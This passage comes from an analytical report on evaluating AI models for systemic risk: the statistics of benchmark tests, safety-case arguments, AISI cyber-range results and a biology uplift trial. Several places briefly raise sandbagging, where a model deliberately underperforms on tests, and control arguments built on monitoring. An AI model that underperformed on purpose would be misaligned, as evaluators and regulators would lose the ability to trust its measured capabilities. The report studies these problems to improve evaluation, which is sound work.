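Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. With that many, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, or cut them a hundredfold if the rate is below about 1 in 11,000. For harms this rare, Kaur advises relying on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The rates of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are largely unmeasured, so the paper does not claim that any of them is that rare.

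The limit of 100,000 may be too low where a computer can do the scoring. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI. Evaluators can also learn more from each sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. The method samples from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the modification. This requires the model's weights (its parameters), which a developer has but an outside evaluator often lacks. Kaur's impossibility result therefore applies to tests that count the failures of an unmodified model.

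### Can a clean test outweigh a failure?

Kaur also compares a clean test with one that has a single failure, measuring evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For 520 prompts, the clean test is the stronger evidence only if the harm rate under elevated risk is above about 0.13%. At 0.1%, a clean test multiplies the odds of safety by 1.3, while one failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5.

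The claim about higher rates is arithmetically correct but easy to misread. In Kaur's example, the rate is 1% and the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure. But at that rate both results favour safety. A risky model would be expected to fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure fits the acceptable model better. Kaur notes that a single failure switches from evidence of risk to evidence of safety as the rate rises, which happens at about 0.27%.

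A clean test is therefore stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and both are weak evidence in that range. At 0.2%, the clean test shifts the odds by a factor of 1.7 and the failure by a factor of 1.2. This is a much smaller concession to benchmarks than the paper's abstract suggests.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied the calculations to eight published test suites. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, evaluators need 299 prompts to keep a risky model's chance of passing below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are big enough. At 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. At that rate, a risky model would have a 59% chance of passing a test the size of AdvBench and a 73% chance of passing one the size of StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. At 1 in 100,000, AdvBench would have to be nearly 600 times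 its current size to meet the same 5% limit.

Comparing two models, as a developer must do to show that its model is safer than a baseline model, takes even more prompts. If one model fails once in 100 prompts and the other once in 200, a test the size of AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, has a 59% chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

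These figures depend only on the number of prompts in each suite and the harm rates Kaur assumed. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, the largest of the eight, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is a useful guide to what tests of these sizes could establish, but it does not measure how well the suites work.

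### Why one good trial can beat thousands of weak ones

Even a risky model will pass most prompts in a benchmark, so each pass is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose a team of experts runs a campaign against the model, adapting its approach along the way. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio, risky to acceptable, of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 1/9. Evaluators would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

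A high success rate against risky models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If campaigns succeed against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, failure is still two-thirds as likely with a risky model as with an acceptable one. Five such failures provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign of the better kind. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The paper describes the difference between the two kinds of campaign as two orders of magnitude, but its numbers give a roughly fivefold difference per campaign.

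To find out how good a test is, evaluators have to try it on a model they know is dangerous, called a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests expose them. The rule of three shows why the number of control runs matters too. If a test exposes the dangerous model in ten runs out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With that miss rate, and the same 10% success rate against acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only about 3.5. The control also has to behave like the model being tested, which it won't if that model deliberately underperforms.

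### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The formulas assume independent trials, but test authors often write many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of variants and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%, and at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean test cuts the odds about twofold instead of fourteenfold. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for formal reports.

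An adaptive campaign, in which an expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer, counts as one independent trial, however many prompts it includes. Counting a hundred such prompts as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence of safety. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is the report that Anthropic published with Claude 2 in 2023. Evaluators sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found harmful output for four of the prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer matters too. It cannot be calculated, because the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

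A test that asks each question only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models. One of them, Olmo-3-7B, gave a harmful answer to one question when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to about 56 questions when each was asked 10,000 times. They also found that ordinary rewording, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore pass a test of 520 prompts with no failures even if many of those prompts, and many more rewordings of them, would sometimes produce harmful answers.

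### Test prompts and real use

A test with zero failures puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real users' queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, and their designers never meant them to. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble the requests of people who want to cause harm, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

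Using real conversations makes a test more representative. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests using prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The predicted rates were less reliable, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

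Replaying ordinary traffic is a poor way to detect rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it does is about 10%. The people a regulator worries about most may also send too few requests to appear in the sample.

Real use also involves far more requests than a test does. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of passing the 520-prompt test, yet it would give about 100 such answers to a million similar requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to narrow this gap by estimating how likely each test prompt is to produce harm, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the misuse risk among 90,000,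 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is more informative than a count of zero, but the method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source.

### What counts as a failure

The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule. Angell and colleagues used an automatic scorer that rated answers to harmful questions from 0 to 1, and they counted answers rated 0.75 or above as harmful. A lower cut-off would have produced more failures. Kaur points out that a stricter rule, which also counts milder answers as harmful, can produce enough failures for a feasible test to be informative, but the regulator has to care about those milder answers. If the scorer misses half of all harmful answers, the limit on the harm rate after 520 clean results doubles to about 1.15%.

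Evaluators have to fix both the rule and the model's settings before they see the results. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at one level of randomness and four at a higher level. An evaluator who reported only the lower setting would have reported zero failures.

### A low rate is not an inability

All these calculations concern how often a model produces harm, but the legal question may be whether it can produce any. A model that can help with an attack but almost always refuses would do well on AdvBench. That result would be of little use in a European exemption case, because the Commission disregards safeguards.

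If the question is whether a model is capable of harm, one reproduced failure is much stronger evidence than it was in the comparison of rates. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure gives false alarms 1% of the time, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. A test with no failures is also good evidence of inability if it would expose nine out of ten capable models. In Kaur's view, a test with no failures leaves the odds almost unchanged however many prompts it contains, but this applies to prompts to which even a capable model rarely gives a harmful answer.

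When a model succeeds only occasionally, its success rate still affects how much it helps. Someone who can check each answer automatically, such as a programmer testing code, can try a thousand times and keep the one that works, but a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is little help to a person who cannot tell which answer is right. Before a developer can calculate how many trials it needs, the regulator has to decide how reliable the model's help must be to make a difference.

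## The argument that a model is unable to do harm: a template for cyberattacks

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is evidence of harmlessness only if a model that fails those tasks could not help with a real attack. That link needs its own argument. Engineers in other dangerous industries make this kind of argument in a safety case, a method that the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They start the safety case when development starts and revise it until the system is retired, whereas a test report covers a single moment.

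Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out how AI developers could argue in this way that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed
- control: the system might be able to, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it
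- trustworthiness: the system could, but it reliably behaves as intended
- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. For a provider contesting its classification in the European Union, only an inability argument has much chance of succeeding. The Commission disregards safeguards, which rules out control arguments, and it would probably also treat training a model to refuse harmful requests as a safeguard.

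Developers relied on the argument that their models were unable to do harm long before anyone wrote it out. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed in Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly used low test scores to justify their releases.

### From a broad claim to a test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out the full argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The team chose cyberattacks because researchers understand the routes to harm fairly well, and argued from inability because that is the simplest argument. They call the template a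 proof of concept and say it does not guarantee safety.

The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evaluators can test them. Some steps split a claim into parts, which works only if the parts together cover the whole claim. Others replace a claim about the real world with one about a test, which works only if the test resembles the real world closely enough. Goemans and colleagues list these conditions next to each step, along with "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

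One branch of such a case, for an invented model, might run as follows:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It creates no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks, meaning attacks of known kinds.
3. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
4. It performs below apprentice level on a set of practice challenges in finding weaknesses.
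5. In a supervised automated test it solved 9 of 50 challenges, while apprentices solve 20 on average.

Evaluators can observe only the last of these. A complete case would need more branches, including one for exploiting weaknesses once someone has found them.

### What "no unacceptable risk" leaves open

Goemans and colleagues do not define "unacceptable" numerically, because they think nobody can yet reliably check an AI model against a numerical risk limit. They leave the decision to someone outside the safety case, who must also weigh the model's benefits. The cyber claim is part of a broader claim that the model is safe overall. To support the broader claim, a developer would need similar cases for biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers, and would have to show that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. A successful cyber case therefore cannot by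 itself exempt a model under the broad European definition of systemic risk.

The step from the first claim to the second divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every possible attack. Nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer instead has to show that it monitors how people use the model, will revise the safety case if a new threat appears, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

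This half of the case fails if an attack does its damage before anyone notices, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. It fails more obviously for a downloadable model, since the developer can't recall the copies. It is also a weak basis for requesting an exemption, because monitoring and responding to incidents are much like the duties the provider wants to avoid, and the Commission might count them as safeguards and so disregard them.

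### Choosing the attacker

The third claim concerns what Goemans and colleagues call a risk model, a combination of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. Attackers range from novices to well-funded states, and targets from poorly defended organisations to hardened infrastructure. Nobody can test every combination, so the developer tests at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, and infers that a model that fails these would fail the harder ones too.

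That inference holds only if the developer has found the easiest harmful scenarios. It may have missed some, because governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities to fill the gaps. The inference also holds only if tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people, which is far from certain. A model might search a huge amount of code for an obscure flaw and still do badly at a simple deception that any confident person could manage.

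The claim as worded also leaves out the number of attacks. A model that makes nobody more skilled could still let one competent criminal attack a hundred targets instead of five. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that future versions should cover the number of attacks as well as their sophistication, and possibly attacks by AI systems acting on their own. These are serious omissions in late 2026, and a developer using the template now would have to add risk models for both.

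### Tasks that stand for attacks

Evaluators can't responsibly test whether a model can attack a power station by letting it try, so they use proxy tasks. In this case, the tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. A computer can score these challenges because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

The step from the third claim to the fourth requires that a model that does badly on the challenges would also be little help in attacking real infrastructure. Easy challenges are the cautious choice, because a model that can't do something simpler than the real attack probably can't do the real attack, whereas failing at something harder proves little. The evaluators choose the tasks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead them to pick ones the model does poorly on. They also warn that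 scores on separate skills may not show what a model can do when it combines them. They recommend having outsiders check the choice of tasks.

The pass mark needs its own evidence. Ideally, the developer measures how many challenges non-experts and apprentices solve with only the internet. In the invented case, apprentices solve 20 of 50 and the model solves 9, which seems a comfortable margin. If those apprentices were unusually good and ordinary ones solve only 10, the model is almost at the ordinary level. Volunteers may also be less determined than real attackers. Expert estimates are cheaper than an experiment, but they can be wrong in the same direction.

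### Running the test

Evaluators can let people use the model through a chat window, let it work alone as an agent, or let it work as an agent with hints from a person. The choice has to match what an attacker would do. A chat-only test is not enough, because someone with technical skill can build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model.

The main weakness of the invented result is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out and what the model could do with more effort. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would also make the result misleading. Chance is a smaller concern, because if the 50 challenges are a fair sample, a model that solves 9 of them probably has a true success rate below about 30%, still short of the apprentices' 40%.

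How hard evaluators should try depends on the attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a state, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use the best known prompts, tools and further training, and to continue until more effort brings little improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual runs. This could still fall short because a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. Requiring a lower score to pass gives some protection, because the model then has to be weaker.

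The result also has to stay true after release. Clymer and colleagues make this a separate premise of any inability argument, because a model may learn from its users or someone may train it further.

### How much confidence the whole chain deserves

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities instead. The invented branch depends on at least five assumptions, about the choice of attackers, the tasks, the pass mark, the test setup and the effort put into the test. If each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 59%. To raise that to 90%, each assumption would need about a 98% chance of being right.

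A false assumption doesn't make the model dangerous, but it leaves a European provider, who bears the burden of proof, with the extra duties.

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It says confidence should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous, because small doubts about the tasks, the pass mark or sandbagging begin to matter. If the invented model had solved 19 challenges instead of 9, it would still be below the pass mark and the argument would have the same form, but nobody should find it convincing. The earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a simpler sketch of an inability case and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

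AISI expects developers of more capable systems to need further arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse. That is sensible advice for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a provider seeking a European exemption can't rely on safeguards, so it can't make its case once the claim that the model is unable to do harm is no longer convincing.

### Routes that nobody tested

A more basic objection is that the evaluators may not have tested for the relevant danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that fails a task may succeed with better tools, or may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test. They add that AI systems learn from different material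 than people do and may have very different strengths. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that human experts miss.

They accept that testing could in principle show that an existing model doesn't add to the risk of misuse, but the evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at finding harmful uses. Evaluators might manage this against amateurs, particularly if they can work with a version of the model without safety training, or train it specifically for the dangerous task. They probably can't do it against states. And if anyone can download the model, attackers can do everything the evaluators can, with no deadline.

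In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they have considered every important threat. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, and that development should stop if developers can't justify their assumptions. A regulator can apply the idea without stopping development, by refusing a developer's request for an exemption if an assumption lacks support.

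Clymer and colleagues agree that evaluators will inevitably miss some routes. They propose a margin of safety, which means showing that the model is well short of dangerous. Suppose evaluators have three versions of an attack task, which take a professional ten minutes, two hours and three days. One model fails the two-hour version, while another completes it but fails the three-day version. If the evaluators use only the longest version, both models score zero. With all three, they can see that the weaker model would need a large improvement before it could do anything serious, whichever route it took.

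This is a good reply as long as most attacks draw on the same general skills, such as programming, planning and recovering from mistakes, because a margin makes up for missed routes only if they need skills that the tests covered. Clymer and colleagues' example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a very weak language model from 2019, and it's hard to disagree. The reply is weaker for a model with uneven skills. A developer could train a mediocre model on a huge private collection of faulty code, and it might become excellent at finding one kind of flaw while remaining poor at everything the evaluators measured.

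Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but say they scale poorly to more capable systems. They point out that a system able to do half of all intellectual work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities.

### How quickly the best models overtook the tests

AISI's simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, show how fast a margin can disappear. The first, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

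| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
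| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish The Last Ones, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, did not finish in any of its ten attempts but averaged 16 steps. A developer who reported only complete attacks could have presented Opus 4.6 as unable to take over the network, even though it completed half the steps on average.

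AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. It failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, though a careless author of a safety case might have.

The finding was out of date about a month later. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The new version had the same name, so a safety case that identified the model only by name would have seemed to cover it too.

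AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the range without human help in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

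The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack. According to Zorz's account of AISI's technical report, the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to incidents. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked recent updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and, unlike most organisations' networks, used no cloud services. These differences are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any well-run company, but they are little help to a developer who has to show that its model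 can't. AISI also expects that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### A model that fails the hardest test

The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy still stands, but a developer could not build a sound inability case on it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the cyber testing company Irregular, includes the older model's results on shorter tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI rates its cyber capability "High", one level below "Critical". The Zero Energy result shows only that the model did not break into a fairly well-defended network on its own, and many possible victims have much weaker defenses. The template starts from the easiest risk models because a developer who started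 from the hardest could make a very capable model look harmless.

In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out the Critical level, which a model can reach by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. By December, AISI had seen the same model defeat a hardened network eleven times. The two evaluators used different targets, and Irregular's may have been harder, so both results could be correct. But a regulator who had read only the September result could still have been far too confident that the model was unable to do harm.

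### Which models could still make the argument

In the 2025 Transformer article, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that arguments that models are unable to do harm would fail within a year. He was roughly right about cyberattacks by the leading models. There is no credible argument that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos Preview are unable to carry out harmful cyberattacks. The same is true of models somewhat behind them, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6, because their safety margins are too small or they already do well on easier attacks.

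The argument has a better chance of working for older language models. The news site The Decoder reports that in AISI's results for The Last Ones, models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest models kept improving with more computation. AISI gave GPT-4o at most 10 million tokens, a tenth of what it gave Mythos Preview, but the early plateau is some evidence that more tokens wouldn't have helped much. A provider of a model like this would need to repeat the test with current tools and also show a wide margin on easier tasks.

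Llama 3.1 405B would be worth testing for the same reason. It is well above the European threshold, yet it scored below GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' measure of general capability. But because its weights are public, Meta would have to account for any capabilities that others might add through further training, and could not promise to withdraw the model if a new kind of attack appeared. The model would therefore need a wider safety margin than one that stays on its developer's servers.

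Video generators above the threshold probably have the easiest case, provided that they cannot write software or operate a computer.

This argument is much less promising for new general-purpose language models, even those just above 10^25 FLOP. Developers now get more capability from the same compute, and they train most such models to write code and work as agents, which are the skills an attacker needs. A provider that makes its case before training can offer only forecasts, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators cannot reliably predict which specific capabilities a future model will have.

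## The 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

Cyber ranges show what a model can do on its own, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work, so a regulator needs to know how much a model helps that person. The largest public test of this is a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported that novices with the leading AI models of the time completed a series of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the series, which makes the result hard to interpret, though a developer could cite it as evidence that even very large models don't help amateurs build biological weapons.

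### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biology or a related subject. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet group and 77 to a model group, which could use AI models as well as the internet. Random assignment meant the groups differed only by chance and in their access to models, so a large enough gap in results could be attributed to the models.

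Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials, so nobody made anything dangerous. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received no instruction beyond safety training. They had to find procedures and choose materials themselves. They could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging.

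The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. This makes the trial more relevant to a European exemption, since the Commission disregards safeguards. However, a model without classifiers may still refuse requests because of its training. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they were assigned to groups.

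Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, filing their hypothesis and main outcome before it began. They filed a full analysis plan later, but before they knew who was in which group. The staff who scored the samples didn't know either. These precautions stop researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best. Hong and colleagues still changed some of the rules. On the second day, after few participants had passed the warm-up task, they made it easier to move on from it. Before anyone had submitted samples for one of the core tasks, they lowered the amount of product it required, to match what the supplied kit could yield. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for another core task to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little of one material. They still didn't know the groups at that point, so they could not have used the change to favour either one.

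### What happened

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the model group did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The model group had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in cell culture (growing living cells in the laboratory), where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Model users also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance of finding a significant difference by luck.

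The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI access had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. A statistical model that treats the steps as a sequence gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

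Another analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Both analyses are exploratory and deserve less weight than the main outcome, but the best guess from all the data is that the models helped a little.

### Which effects the main result leaves possible

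The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points below the internet group's. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with this result. A sound method for calculating the interval will produce one that contains the true difference in 95% of trials.

The textbook method starts with the standard error of the difference, where p is a group's success rate and n its size:

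√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.052 × 0.948)/77 + (0.066 × 0.934)/76] ≈ 0.038

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 7.5 points, so the interval runs from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This method is unreliable with only four or five successes in each group. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which first calculates a separate interval for each group, here 2.0% to 12.6% with models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. The upper limit combines the distance from the model group's rate up to its upper limit (7.4 points) with the distance from the internet group's rate down to its lower limit (3.7 points):

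−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ +6.9 points

The lower limit, calculated in the same way, is −9.9 points. Anyone can now check which effects fit the result:

| Possible effect of the models | Increase in success | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many successes again (6.6% to 9.9%) | 3.3 points | Yes |
| Twice as many (6.6% to 13.2%) | 6.6 points | Yes, just |
| Three times as many (6.6% to 19.7%) | 13.2 points | No |
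| What forecasters expected (12% to 27%) | 15 points | No |
| What the trial's planners assumed (18.8% to 40.4%) | 21.6 points | No |

The uncertainty is larger when the result is expressed as a ratio, because the internet group's success rate is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for the model group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

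### "Not significant" and "no different"

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If the models made no difference and the nine successes were distributed at random among the participants, four or more would be in the model group about 76% of the time. The result therefore provides no evidence that the models help, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because a modestly helpful model could easily have produced the same result.

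A trial's statistical power is its chance of giving a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, which required about 75 people per group, based on the success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests had suggested. They calculate that with so few successes, the power was only 36% if the models doubled the odds of success, which would nearly double the success rate, to about 12%. It was 73% if the models tripled the odds, for a rate of about 17%. The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

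Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effect sizes are plausible than the power is. The model group did slightly worse than the comparison group, so a doubling is less plausible than the power figures alone would suggest.

A developer who wants to show that a model makes no difference needs an equivalence test. The test starts with the assumption that the model makes a difference large enough to matter, and the data must be strong enough to reject it. The smallest difference that matters has to be set as a number, called the margin. In the standard version, the whole confidence interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. A regulator worried about misuse only needs the upper end of the interval to be below the margin, since a model that makes novices less successful is not a danger.

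In an ordinary trial, recruiting few people helps a developer who hopes to find no effect. It hurts the developer in an equivalence test, because the confidence interval will be too wide to fit inside the margin. Equivalence testing therefore suits a law that places the burden of proof on the provider.

The number of people needed per group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

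The first number allows a 5% chance of passing a model whose effect is as large as the margin, and the second gives a model with no effect a 90% chance of passing. If p, the success rate, is 6.6% in both groups, the results are:

| Largest increase the regulator would tolerate | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 105 |
| 5 points | about 420 |
| 2 points | about 2,640 |

Even a margin of 5 percentage points is generous. If 66 out of 1,000 novices succeed with the internet, that margin would allow a model to raise the number to 116.

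Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which looks for a benefit, and reported no equivalence margin. Their upper limit of 6.9 points is within a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. Applying either margin now would be unfair, because a developer who has seen the results can always choose a margin that the trial meets, such as 7 points.

### Evidence against a large effect

Within these limits the trial is real evidence, and its result was not what most experts had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people who forecast the result before it was known. Their median forecasts were that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed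 without AI. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. The trial clearly contradicts the typical forecast, but the superforecasters' predicted increase of eight percentage points is only just outside its confidence interval.

The trial also suggests that benchmarks overstate practical help. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in a personal post for METR that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The participants had o3 for eight weeks, and nearly all still failed. One reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do delicate work is more useful than reading about it.

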